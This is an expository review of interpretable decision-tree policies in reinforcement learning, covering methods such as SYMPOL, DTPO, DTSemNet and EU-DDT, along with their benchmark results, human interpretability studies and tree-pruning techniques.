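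It is unclear how much of the Lunar Lander loss comes from single-feature tests. Marton and colleagues warn that SYMPOL may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships. However, the fixed-leaf ICCTs scored close to 200 on the continuous version with 32 leaves, so single-feature tests don't rule out a decent score. The comparison is loose because the actions and the training algorithm differed, but poor training is probably part of the explanation.

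SYMPOL does better in MiniGrid, where testing a single feature is often a sensible way to split. It came within about 0.01 of the network on four of the five tasks and beat it by 0.953 to 0.760 on the larger lava room. It also did better than imitation when the training method was A2C, which is less stable. On MountainCar with A2C, SYMPOL scored 58, while the network and the trees trained to imitate it stayed around 0.

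The average of 50.5 nodes counts only those left after redundant tests were removed, and averages for individual tasks ranged from 23 on MountainCar to 79 on Acrobot. Some SYMPOL trees are easy to summarize. One for MountainCar mostly accelerates in the direction the car is already moving. A 59-node CartPole tree is harder to justify, because many of its lower tests check the cart's position, which Marton and colleagues say isn't needed to solve the task.

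### DTPO: refitting the tree to the policy gradient

Vos and Verwer avoid substitute derivatives altogether. Their method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), uses the policy gradient to work out how the action probabilities should change, then fits a new crisp tree to the changed probabilities:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Let the current tree act for 10,000 steps, and use a neural-network critic to estimate the advantage of each action.
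3. For each recorded state, move the log-probabilities one step along the gradient and apply a softmax to get target probabilities.
4. Fit a new tree to these targets with a standard greedy algorithm for regression trees.
5. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective. Otherwise, keep the old one.
6. Train the critic, discard the data and return to step 2.

If $l$ stands for the log-probabilities in a state and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the targets are

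$$Y = \text{softmax}\big(l+\eta\,\nabla L(l)\big)$$

Suppose the tree gives "push left" and "push right" 0.5 each, the agent pushes left, and the advantage is 1. With $\eta=1$ and the gradient taken for this state alone, the log-probabilities change by +0.5 and −0.5. The new targets are 0.73 and 0.27. With an advantage of −1, they would be 0.27 and 0.73. If pushing left works well when the pole leans left and badly when it leans right, the two groups of states get different targets, and the greedy algorithm finds a test on the pole's angle that separates them.

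DTPO takes gradients only with respect to the tree's outputs, so the splits don't need to be differentiable. It borrows this idea from gradient boosting, which adds a small correcting tree at every round. Adding trees this way would soon produce hundreds of them, so DTPO replaces the whole tree each round.

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, limiting both to 16 leaves. VIPER's teacher was a DQN. The table shows seven of the tasks, with returns averaged over three seeds.

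| Task | DTPO tree | VIPER tree | PPO network | DQN teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 494 | 367 | 493 | 306 |
| Acrobot | −85 | −87 | −79 | −66 |
| CartPole, swinging the pole up | 414 | 444 | 517 | 599 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −628 | −207 | −149 | −154 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 49.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 0.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

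VIPER had the higher average on ten of the 17 tasks and DTPO on seven, though several differences were tiny. DTPO tended to do better on tasks where PPO beat Q-learning, and VIPER on tasks where Q-learning beat PPO. In the navigation task, for example, the DQN found no useful policy for VIPER to copy.

In tic-tac-toe, VIPER's tree did poorly even though its teacher was excellent. A tree with sixteen leaves can't represent a near-perfect strategy, and one trained to copy such a strategy may use up its leaves on decisions that hardly affect the result. DTPO instead searches for the actions that win most often with the leaves available. Among these tasks, this result is the best evidence for training a small tree on reward even when a good teacher is available.

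On Pendulum, by contrast, VIPER's 16-leaf tree scored −207, so a good tree of that size exists, but DTPO didn't find it. Vos and Verwer acknowledge that DTPO can converge to local optima.

In a separate test that kept the best of six seeds, a tree with only four leaves was enough for a nearly perfect CartPole policy. The tree pushes toward the side the pole leans to, whichever way the pole is rotating. Swinging the pole up took at least 64 leaves.

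### What the three methods guarantee and what they cost

ICCT, SYMPOL and DTPO all guarantee that the splits a reader sees are the ones used in training, but not that the tree is good. The leaves can also change slightly at the end, because an agent must explore while it trains. ICCT removes the noise around its leaf outputs, and DTPO gives each leaf a single action before choosing its final tree.

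Crisp single-feature tests also allow guarantees about individual decisions. Each leaf covers a box in the state space, so a program can list every possible output for a given range of states. Paleja and colleagues give the example of checking that a car never accelerates beyond some limit when a person is within five metres. The computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features, even when the leaves contain formulas. The check covers one decision at a time and can't show that a whole drive will be safe.

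Guaranteeing the quality of the tree requires a different kind of method. Vos and Verwer's earlier OMDT writes the entire task as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and searches for the best tree of a given size. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) report in *SPOT* that OMDT was practical up to about 10,000 states and depths of 5 to 7. Their own method is faster because it alternates between evaluating the current tree and solving for a better one. Each step finds the optimal tree, but only for the current estimates of future reward. Both methods need a complete list of states and the probability of every transition, so they can't be used on tasks such as Lunar Lander unless someone first divides the continuous state space into a finite number of states.

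SYMPOL needs the least compute of the three reinforcement learning methods. On one graphics card, a million steps took an average of 29 seconds across four of the control tasks, compared with 24 seconds for a neural network. DTPO used 15 million steps per task and usually finished within two hours on a single processor core. It needs large batches because it builds each new tree from scratch, so anything missing from the latest 10,000 steps is lost. ICCT trains with Soft Actor-Critic, which can reuse old experience, but ICCT's best results depend on formulas that make the leaves harder to read. ICCT is built for numerical actions, DTPO handles only a choice among fixed actions, and SYMPOL handles both.

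They also tend to fail in different ways. ICCT and SYMPOL adjust an existing tree, so a misleading gradient can keep a node testing the wrong feature, and one change near the root can disrupt everything below it. DTPO can replace any test in any round, but its greedy algorithm chooses each split for its immediate benefit, so it could miss splits that help only in combination. It still scored the full 1,000 on Xor, where the right action depends on whether two coordinates lie on the same side of a boundary and neither coordinate helps alone. The PPO network averaged 488 on the same task.

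When a good decision depends on a weighted sum of features, all three still need many single-feature tests to approximate it, unless the leaves can compute the sum, as they can in ICCT.

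## Keeping several features in each split

A tree that tests a weighted sum of several features in each node doesn't need many single-feature tests to approximate the same split. It also avoids the conversion step that discards all but one feature in each node. DTSemNet trains a tree whose oblique tests are crisp from the start, while EU-DDT keeps the tree soft and pushes each gate to rely on a few features.

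### Writing a crisp oblique tree as a network

*Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) introduced DTSemNet, which rewrites a crisp oblique tree as a small neural network that picks the same leaf in every state. The network uses only sums and ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0, so ordinary gradient descent can train it. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) extended the method.

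Take a tree with two tests. If the root's score $z_1 = w_1\cdot x-\varphi_1$ is positive, the state goes left to leaf A. Otherwise it goes right to the second test, where a positive $z_2$ leads to leaf B and a negative one to leaf C. The network computes this in three steps:

1. Compute $z_1$ and $z_2$. Their weights and thresholds are the only numbers that training changes.
2. Feed each score into two ReLU units, $p_i=\max(0,z_i)$ and $n_i=\max(0,-z_i)$. One of them equals the size of the score, and the other is 0.
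3. For each leaf, add up all the units except those that are positive only when the state turns away from that leaf.

Leaf A requires a left turn at the root, so its sum omits $n_1$. The second test isn't on its path, so it keeps both $p_2$ and $n_2$:

$$A=p_1+p_2+n_2,\qquad B=n_1+p_2,\qquad C=n_1+n_2$$

| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | A | B | C | Highest leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | A |
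| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | B |
| −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |

The leaf with the largest sum is always the one the tree would choose. Every unit missing from that leaf's sum is 0, so the sum equals the full total, $|z_1|+|z_2|$. For any other leaf, the state fails at least one test on the path, which lowers the sum by the size of that test's score. Ties occur only when a state lies exactly on a boundary.

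The last layer gives each action the highest score among the leaves assigned to it. The designer makes these assignments before training, and training moves the boundaries between the leaves. On CartPole, this two-test tree has ten trainable parameters.

### Why this version has a gradient

A crisp tree outputs only its action, but the network also outputs the margin by which that action scored highest. Suppose leaves A and C push left and leaf B pushes right. In the table's second state, pushing right scores 1.5 and pushing left scores 1, so $z_2$ would have to fall by 0.5 before the tree chose C. In larger trees too, the highest-scoring action's lead over another action is the smallest total change in test scores that would make the tree choose that other action. Training therefore adjusts the tests that are easiest to flip.

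PPO turns the action scores into probabilities with a softmax, as it does for any network. In this state, the agent pushes right with probability 0.62 while it explores, whereas the finished tree always pushes right. The "approximation-free" claim therefore applies to the choice of the highest-scoring action, not to the random policy used for exploration. But multiplying all the weights and thresholds by ten would raise 0.62 to 0.99 without changing the tree's decisions, so training can remove most of this difference.

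### Results with fixed actions

The tests mainly compared DTSemNet with DGT (dense gradient trees), which also trains crisp oblique trees but uses the straight-through estimator at every node. They also included ICCT, VIPER and a neural network. All the trees for a given task had the same depth. The table gives average returns over five seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed.

| Task (tree depth) | DTSemNet | Network | DGT | ICCT | VIPER |
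|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (4) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 496 | 500 |
| Acrobot (4) | −82.5 | −84.0 | −83.1 | −88.6 | −83.9 |
| Lunar Lander (5) | 252.5 ± 3.9 | 245 ± 14.5 | 183.6 ± 14.6 | −85 ± 16.3 | 86.7 ± 7.9 |
| Zerglings (6) | 15.5 ± 2.1 | 10.5 ± 0.2 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 9.4 ± 1.1 | 10.6 ± 0.5 |

DTSemNet solved discrete Lunar Lander with a 32-leaf tree. On the same task, the best soft tree that Silva and colleagues trained on reward scored 97.9, and SYMPOL scored −57.

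Most of the gain on Lunar Lander seems to come from the oblique splits. DGT scored 269 points more than ICCT, although both use the straight-through estimator, and DTSemNet scored 69 more than DGT. On Zerglings, DGT did slightly worse than ICCT, so oblique splits alone didn't help and the training method probably made the difference. ICCT is a poor representative of single-feature trees because it was designed for numerical actions, but judging by SYMPOL's score, a better one would probably also have scored poorly on Lunar Lander.

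In *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees*, the Lunar Lander tree matched a network about five times its size. The tree has 279 parameters, from 31 tests with eight weights and a threshold each, while the network has about 1,500, from two layers of 32 units. These counts, calculated from the sizes the paper lists, contradict its description of the networks as having as many parameters as the trees.

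On 14 classification data sets, DTSemNet was only 0.85 percentage points more accurate than DGT on average. Panda and colleagues argue that errors from approximate gradients may accumulate over the many updates of reinforcement learning. The larger gaps on Lunar Lander and Zerglings fit this argument, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

### Bipedal Walker at three depths

For numerical actions, DTSemNet puts a linear formula in each leaf, as some versions of ICCT do. Selecting one leaf's formula is again a hard choice with no gradient, so the 2024 version uses the straight-through estimator once, at the output. The results for numerical actions therefore compare a method that has one approximate step with methods that have many.

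In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot learns to walk. The policy takes a state of 24 numbers and outputs four numbers that move the legs. The networks in this table get larger as the trees do, and DGT has formulas in its leaves like the others.

| Tree depth | DTSemNet | Network | DGT | ICCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 309.7 ± 4.5 | 221.3 ± 40.1 | 120.9 ± 76.9 | 301.3 ± 3.1 |
| 7 | 315.0 ± 3.4 | 297.4 ± 6.3 | 163.0 ± 69.5 | 176.6 ± 71.8 |
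| 8 | 306.7 ± 5.6 | 315.3 ± 6.9 | 244.5 ± 61.8 | 112.2 ± 60.4 |

ICCT's return fell from 301 to 177 and then 112 as its trees got deeper. A deeper tree can represent everything a shallower one can, so the drop suggests a problem in training. DTSemNet stayed above 300 at all three depths, and the 2024 paper treats this contrast as further proof that the approximations do harm. But DGT also has a straight-through step at every node, and its return rose with depth, so the number of such steps can't be the whole explanation. The paper lists each method's training settings only at that method's best depth. If ICCT used its depth-6 settings at every depth, they may have been a poor fit for the deeper trees.

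At depth 6, ICCT was only about 8 points behind DTSemNet. On the continuous version of Lunar Lander, it scored 255.6 to DTSemNet's 277.2, a far smaller gap than on the discrete version. Being able to compute weighted sums in the tests matters less when the leaves can compute them.

### Removing the last straight-through step

Panda and colleagues describe two problems with the remaining straight-through step. It lets the formulas in all the leaves influence every test, even formulas far from the leaf the state reached. It also trains only the formula in that one leaf. If an update sends the state to a neighbouring leaf, the formula there hasn't been trained on it and does badly, so later updates tend to send the state back, and many leaves end up almost unused.

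Their replacement keeps the $k$ leaves with the highest scores and averages those leaves' formulas, weighted by a softmax of the scores. In the state where A, B and C score 0.5, 1.5 and 1, using $k=2$ and a softmax temperature of 0.5 gives B a weight of 0.73 and C a weight of 0.27. If B's formula gives a force of 2 and C's gives −1, the output is 1.19. Training on this state now updates both formulas and the test that separates them.

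Training starts with $k=4$ and ends with $k=1$. At $k=1$ the tests get no gradient, so only the formulas continue to learn. Each formula trains first on states for which its leaf ranks first or second, and then only on states that reach it. In reinforcement learning, every round of updates goes through these stages, but the agent always acts with the highest-ranked leaf.

The method is approximation-free in that, at each value of $k$, the program computes gradients for the same function that produced the output. But when $k$ is above 1, that function mixes a few leaves, and switching to one leaf changes the output in the example from 1.19 to 2. This is a mild form of the discretization problem. The final training of the formulas can partly correct this change, and the agent's returns already come from the crisp tree.

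The clearest evidence for the change comes from a task in which a tree with 32 leaves predicts where along the body a CT slice was taken. Only 8 leaves received more than 180 examples each with the straight-through step, compared with 20 with the new method, and the average error fell from 1.45 to 1.09. A hybrid that averaged several leaves but trained only one formula per example had 15 leaves with more than 180 examples.

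The gains in reinforcement learning were smaller. The return rose from 277.2 to 282.5 on continuous Lunar Lander and from 315.0 to 325.4 on Bipedal Walker. Some of this increase may come from extra gradient steps, since the new training loop has stages that the 2024 version lacked. The results for discrete actions didn't change, because that version never used the estimator.

### Freezing a soft tree without dropping features

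Moayyedi and Yang convert a soft tree into a crisp oblique one. Once their schedule has lowered the temperature far enough, they "freeze" the tree, which is the usual conversion without reducing each split to one feature. Freezing can still introduce rounding errors, but it can't send a state down the wrong branch by dropping features.

They add an L1 penalty to shrink unneeded weights, then prune the frozen tree. If all of a test's weights are nearly zero, its threshold alone decides every case, so they remove the test. They also remove branches that no state can reach, such as a branch that requires $x_1+x_2\le 0$ below a test that requires $x_1+x_2>5$. Contradictions between slanted boundaries are rarely this obvious, so they use a linear program to check whether any state can satisfy all the tests on a path.

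A trained network can also be the teacher for such trees. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) distils agents with numerical actions into crisp oblique trees with formulas in the leaves. At each node, it tries many planes through randomly chosen states and keeps the one for which two formulas, one on each side, best fit the teacher. If the fit is still poor, a further search adjusts the plane.

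The program also simplifies the leaf formulas by dropping any feature whose coefficient is tiny or whose removal hardly raises the error. Checking the error is safer than keeping only the largest weight, because it measures the effect of removing each feature. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report smaller and more faithful models than competing methods on nine control tasks, but their main measure of readability is the number of parameters.

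### A penalty on spread-out weights

Yang keeps the tree soft even when it is in use, so there is no discretization gap. EU-DDT, short for Euclidean-Concentrated Differentiable Decision Tree, instead adds a penalty during training that concentrates the weight at each gate. With $\rho_j$ as feature $j$'s share of the total absolute weight and $d$ features, the concentration of a gate is

$$C=\frac{\sum_j\rho_j^2-\frac1d}{1-\frac1d}$$

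which is 0 when all the shares are equal and 1 when one feature has all the weight. The penalty is one minus the average of $C$ over the gates, multiplied by a chosen strength. The effective number of features from the first section equals $d/(1+(d-1)C)$, so it falls as $C$ rises.

Take the root gate that Marton and colleagues print for CartPole. Its weights are −1.14 for position, −0.30 for velocity, 0.94 for angle and 0.11 for angular velocity. The shares are 0.458, 0.120, 0.378 and 0.044, and their squares add up to 0.369. This gives

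$$C=\frac{0.369-0.25}{0.75}=0.158,\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{0.369}=2.71$$

The gradient shows which weights the penalty favours:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w_j}=\frac{2\,\text{sign}(w_j)}{\left(1-\frac1d\right)\sum_k|w_k|}\Big(\rho_j-\sum_k\rho_k^2\Big)$$

A weight grows if its share exceeds 0.369 and shrinks otherwise. The weight on position grows, and the weights on both velocities shrink. The angle's share is barely above this threshold and falls below it as position's share grows. On its own, the penalty would turn this gate into a test of the cart's position, although the pole's angle and angular velocity are enough to solve CartPole. Only the reward can counteract this, so a penalty that is too strong early in training might make the gate keep whichever feature happened to start with the largest weight.

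The effective number of features also depends on the units. If the state gave the angle in degrees, the gate would need an angle weight of only 0.016 to produce the same outputs, and its effective number of features would drop from 2.71 to 1.75.

### Results on CartPole and MiniPacman

Yang trained the same tree with PPO under four conditions: no penalty, L1, L2 (which penalises squared weights) and the concentration penalty. Success means a return of at least 475 on CartPole and clearing the map on MiniPacman.

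| Measure | No penalty | L1 | L2 | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: success | 100% | 90% | 46.7% | 100% |
| CartPole: effective features per gate | 2.94 | 2.28 | 3.31 | 1.62 |
| CartPole: largest share | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| MiniPacman: success | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MiniPacman: effective features per gate | 9.46 | 6.90 | 8.23 | 1.96 |
| MiniPacman: largest share | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.82 |

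The concentration penalty cut the effective number of features by nearly half on CartPole and by four fifths on MiniPacman, with no loss of success. Each column shows one representative run per task. Yang reports the same overall pattern in both seeds run for each task, which is encouraging, but two seeds are too few to estimate how often training would fail. The comparison with L1 and L2 is weaker still, because those penalties had a strength of 1 on both tasks, while the concentration penalty had a strength of 0.3 on CartPole and 1 on MiniPacman.

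A small loss in performance also wouldn't show up in a success rate of 100%. It would be easier to detect in Yang's classification experiments, which used five seeds each. There, the penalty's effect on accuracy evidently depends on the task. On a data set of wines, the penalty cut the effective number of features from 8.94 to 1.54, and accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9%, or about two more errors among 36 test wines. On handwritten digits, it cut the number from 45.3 to 9.1, and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%.

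### What remains to be read

The 32-leaf DTSemNet tree for Lunar Lander is small, but explaining one of its decisions means reading five weighted sums, or 45 numbers. VIPER's single-feature tree has over 1,300 leaves, but if it were balanced, one decision would take about eleven simple tests. A single decision could therefore be easier to follow in VIPER's tree, though the DTSemNet tree is much easier to understand as a whole. Formulas in the leaves make individual decisions even harder to follow. In the depth-7 Bipedal Walker tree, one decision involves 175 numbers in the tests and another 100 in the leaf.

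A weighted sum is easier to understand when its features measure the same kind of thing. In Moayyedi and Yang's bridge task, the inputs are the proportions of a bridge element in each of four conditions. An oblique split over these inputs resembles a rule that engineers already use. They combine such proportions into a health index, and California flags a bridge for major work when its index falls below 70.

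EU-DDT makes the sums shorter, but its soft gates still send every state to all the leaves. In the MiniPacman tree, the four gates on one path use about 8 effective features in total, down from 38. A full explanation of a decision has to cover all 15 gates, which use about 29, down from 142. Because Yang's tree mixes raw leaf scores, someone who reads only the most probable path may miss the reason for a decision.

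A gate with 82% of its weight on one feature also behaves differently from a single-feature test. If the other 18% belongs to one independent feature that varies just as much, the formula in the section on conversion implies that a test on the main feature alone would send about 7% of states the wrong way. Four such tests in a row would send about a quarter of states to the wrong leaf. Yang leaves testing the tree after it is reduced to single features to future work.

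The concentration penalty could also be applied to a crisp oblique tree. The weights in DTSemNet's tests are ordinary trainable numbers, so the penalty could push each test towards using two or three features while the tree still sends every state to exactly one leaf. Neither Yang nor Panda and colleagues tested this combination.

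## Checking whether people can read the tree

To help a reader, a tree must let them work out what it will do in a given state. It must also be the policy that is actually running, or a faithful copy of it. And reading it should reveal something worth knowing, such as when the agent will fail. Papers on tree policies often call the finished tree interpretable because a few tests along one path lead to one action, but that form alone is not enough to meet these requirements.

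### Working out the action by hand

Silva and colleagues gave an online questionnaire to 15 people. Each person received three CartPole policies: a crisp tree, a crisp rule list and a neural network. For each policy, they traced the calculation by hand for five states and predicted the policy's action in each. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale. The researchers also timed them.

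The tree and the list both got significantly higher ratings than the network. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between policies with the ordinary variation in people's answers, gave F(2, 28) = 19.12 and a p-value below 0.0001. In follow-up comparisons with the network, t was 6.02 for the tree and 4.24 for the list.

People also finished significantly faster with the tree and the list. Silva and colleagues compared the times using Friedman's test, which ranks the three policies separately for each person. The test statistic was 26, and the maximum for 15 people and three policies is 30, so the order must have been much the same for nearly everyone. The paper reports ratings and times but not how many predictions were correct, so it shows that people found the tree quick and comfortable to use, but not that they used it correctly.

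Silva and colleagues simplified the network for the study. It was already a linear model, and they replaced its weights with binary values to make the arithmetic less frustrating. When they showed participants the real network afterwards, people consistently said they would have given up on it. The speed result is more convincing because participants were faster with the tree even though the network had been made easier, but the ratings are harder to interpret because nobody would deploy the binarized network.

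They also pruned the trees, at least in the paper's main text. Tracing the full CartPole tree, which has two redundant tests, would take a little longer.

A later study in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* did measure accuracy. It asked 34 people to calculate the acceleration and lane change that a driving policy would choose. Each person worked with an ICCT, an ICCT written out as text, and a neural network, evaluating each on three inputs for a score out of six. The text version had one short paragraph per leaf, giving the conditions for reaching it and then the action.

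People were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the text, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). The results were similar for a multi-lane ring road and for the stretch of Interstate 94. People did about equally well with the tree and the text, so the benefit seems to come from the rules rather than the diagram.

Two of the study's predictions were wrong. Participants didn't improve with practice, and their first attempt was the fastest and most accurate. Paleja and colleagues suggest that they got tired, or that the first inputs were easier because they came from early in the drive, when there were fewer cars. Showing a picture of the traffic didn't help either. With the tree and the text, it slightly lowered accuracy and ratings and slightly increased the time taken.

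The second failure is less surprising if the task is mostly arithmetic. A person can check whether 0.4 is greater than 0.3 without knowing that 0.4 is the distance to another car. So someone who can follow a tree's instructions may still have little idea what the policy is meant to do.

Both studies also set a fairly low bar, because evaluating a neural network by hand is tedious for anyone. Neither had people read a soft tree or compared small trees with large ones. The studies support using a crisp tree instead of a network but don't help much in choosing between kinds of tree.

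*ReShap* (2026) used a harder game, Ms. Pac-Man, and asked 50 people to infer a decision tree's action in four trials. It measured accuracy, time and trust but tested only one model, so there was nothing to compare the tree with. The tree was also a stand-in for an agent trained with PPO, and it played better than that agent. A participant who inferred the tree's action correctly in every trial could still be wrong about what the agent would do.

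### Two copies of the same agent

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, separates policies that people can read directly from surrogate models, which imitate a policy that people can't read. The survey lists 10 works in which a decision tree is the policy and 17 in which a tree imitates the policy. It counts the trees of Silva and colleagues as policies, which is right if the crisp tree chooses the actions. If the soft tree chooses them, the crisp tree is a surrogate.

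If a surrogate tree shows how an agent makes decisions, two surrogates of the same agent should show roughly the same decision process. Ding and colleagues tested this with soft trees that imitated hand-written policies for CartPole and Lunar Lander. They recorded 10,000 episodes of each policy and trained five trees per setting on the same data. To compare the trees, they normalized the weights, matched each set of weights with its closest counterpart in another tree, and averaged the distances.

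On CartPole, the average distance between two imitators of the same policy was 0.21, compared with 0.90 between an imitator and a random tree. On Lunar Lander, these distances were 0.50 and 0.92, so two imitators were more than half as far from each other as from a random tree. The Lunar Lander imitators chose the same action as the hand-written policy about 85% of the time, but they were 0.84 away from the tests in that policy, almost as far as from a random tree.

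Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Flipping the signs of a gate's weights and threshold and swapping its branches leaves the tree's behavior unchanged, but the distance between the two sets of weights can be large. Weight can also shift between features that change together, as it does between pixels in the heat maps, with little effect on behavior. The distances therefore probably overstate how differently the trees behave, but the problem for readers is no smaller, because they see the weights and would explain each tree differently.

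Ding and colleagues conclude that training trees to imitate an agent is not a suitable way to interpret it. This seems right for anyone who reads only one tree. A more careful reader could train several trees and rely only on the patterns they share, though there might be few on Lunar Lander. Trees trained directly on reward may also differ from run to run, but this matters less because each tree only has to describe its own decisions.

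### A layer of learned features

The hand-written Lunar Lander policy calculates two quantities, roughly how much the lander should turn and how much it should hover, then uses them to choose an engine. An ordinary tree for this policy has to repeat the same calculations on several branches. Ding and colleagues designed cascading decision trees (CDTs) to avoid this repetition.

A CDT consists of two soft trees. Each leaf of the first tree holds a few formulas, each a weighted sum of the original features. The results become the inputs to the second tree, which chooses the action. In both trees, the agent uses only the most probable leaf.

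On CartPole, a CDT trained on reward gave a readable result. Its learned features put most of their weight on the pole's angle and angular velocity, and it pushed left or right depending on the sign of their weighted sum. The sum shows which way the pole is about to fall. This rule is close to the known solution with a single oblique test.

The extra layer also helped with conversion to a crisp tree. The table shows average returns for trees trained by imitation. A CDT's depth is the depth of its feature tree plus that of its decision tree.

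| Tree | Parameters when soft | Soft return | Crisp return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, soft tree, depth 2 | 23 | 500 | 40 |
| CartPole, soft tree, depth 4 | 107 | 500 | 40 |
| CartPole, CDT, depth 1+2 | 38 | 500 | 498 |
| Lunar Lander, soft tree, depth 5 | 407 | 191 | −94 |
| Lunar Lander, CDT, depth 3+2 | 216 | 200 | 7 |

On CartPole, converting the ordinary soft trees cut their agreement with the teacher from 94% to 50%, no better than chance, even at depth 2 with only three gates. So a shallow tree is not necessarily safe to convert. Part of the loss may come from the conversion rule, because Ding and colleagues chose each feature by its signed weight.

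The CDT did better because its conversion doesn't change the formulas. Each test in the decision tree is reduced to one learned feature, but that feature is still a weighted sum of the original features. This was enough to perform well on CartPole but not on Lunar Lander. Even on CartPole, the crisp CDT agreed with the teacher in only 84% of states, down from 95%, despite its nearly perfect return.

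Learned features make the tree harder to read because they have no names. On MountainCar, Ding and colleagues found combinations of position and velocity, which they suggest could be estimates of a future or past position. A feature can also mean different things in different states, because each leaf of the feature tree has its own formulas. In the Lunar Lander CDT above, the feature tree's eight leaves have two formulas each, with 128 weights in total. The decision tree that uses these features has only three tests, but a reader can't understand them without reading the formulas.

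### An agent that followed the wall

The best example of a tree revealing something useful comes from DistShift, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must cross a small room to a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree that solved the task consistently, with a return of 0.939 compared with 0.951 for a neural network.

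Each test in the tree checks whether a certain object is on a certain square of a three-by-three view around the agent. When Marton and colleagues read the rules, they found that the agent had learned not to step into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had not learned to look for the goal or to find a way around the lava. Following the wall happened to lead to the corner where the goal was.

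If this reading is right, the agent should fail when the goal or the lava moves. Marton and colleagues tested this, and the agent got stuck. They then retrained the tree on maps with the goal and lava in random positions. The new tree solved these maps, using rules for avoiding walls and lava and for recognizing the goal and walking into it.

In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Marton and colleagues report that policies people can't read failed in the same way. Moving the goal would have exposed those failures too, but someone would have had to think of that test, whereas reading the tree suggested it. Crisp trees are particularly useful for this because a feature that appears in none of the tree's splits can't affect the action, while a soft tree usually gives every feature at least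 a little weight.

The case is still a demonstration rather than a controlled test. MiniGrid's designers made DistShift to expose this kind of failure, so the researchers knew what to look for. They also show example paths instead of success rates over many maps. A stronger experiment would give people trees from sound and flawed agents, without saying which was which, and ask them to predict where each would fail. Kalra and Brown's CartPole reward tree is encouraging because they also predicted a failure from the tree and then confirmed it.

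A reader may not need to understand the whole tree. Vos and Verwer say their tree for swinging up a pole, trained with a limit of 32 leaves, may be too large to interpret completely. They still saw that two of its subtrees mirrored each other, although nothing in training required this. The symmetry makes sense because left and right are interchangeable in this task, and its absence would have been a reason to look more closely.

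### Fewer nodes

Most researchers measure readability by counting nodes or leaves. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) describes tree size as a widely used practical proxy for explainability. Size is easy to measure, but a tree can be small because it has lost the policy it learned, so size is only worth comparing between trees that perform about equally well. In Marton and colleagues' control tasks, soft trees converted to crisp ones averaged 16.5 nodes, compared with 50.5 for SYMPOL and 291.6 for depth-8 trees that imitated a network. On MountainCar, the converted trees averaged three nodes, or a single test with two leaves, and they failed the task.

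Removing redundant tests, the last step of the usual conversion, is the safest way to shrink a tree, because it doesn't change any action. Finding some redundancies requires knowledge of the task. In MiniGrid, a square with a wall can't also have lava, so testing for lava after finding a wall is redundant, but a program that only compares thresholds won't detect this.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, go further and remove branches that do affect the action. They distil trained networks into crisp trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then cut them down. Their most successful method counts how often the agent visits each node and removes the least visited ones in batches. After each cut it runs the policy again and keeps the smaller tree only if its return is at least

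$$R_{\min}=\min\big(\max(R_{\text{last}}-\Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\big)$$

Here $R_{\text{last}}$ is the return after the previous accepted cut, $\Delta$ is the largest loss allowed in one step, and $\Phi$ is an absolute floor. The ceiling $\Gamma$, which is the original return minus $\Delta$, keeps the requirement from rising if a cut improves the return.

Suppose the original return is 200, the allowed loss is 10 and the floor is 160. The first cut must leave a return of at least 190. If it leaves exactly 190, the next cut must leave at least 180, and so on down to 160. When a batch fails, the program splits it in half and tries again, to find the nodes that matter.

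This check protects a rarely used but important branch only if the test episodes include the emergency that the branch handles.

On CartPole, the method's last cut reduced the tree from eight leaves to six while maintaining its performance. These are some of the steps on the continuous version of Lunar Lander:

| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
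| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves lost only about 13% of the original return, and it scored higher than the 126-leaf tree from which it was cut. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can remove branches that overfit the training data. Chance could also explain the higher score, because returns vary so much between episodes and picking the best of many pruning steps favours a lucky one. The pruned tree's return of 206 is close to the 192 that an ICCT with 32 fixed leaves scored on this task, so a few dozen leaves seem enough for a reasonable landing.

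The program records every accepted cut, so a reader can see what each removed branch contributed. Ringer and Tokic didn't test whether this record, or the smaller tree, helps people understand the policy. They call for user studies of which size measures match how well people understand a tree.

### Inputs that already have names

Ringer and Tokic also note that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its features are clearer. All the readable trees described here depend on clear features. A test on a pole's angle makes sense because someone has already measured and named the angle. With raw pixels, a reader has to rely on heat maps of the weights, which are harder to interpret.

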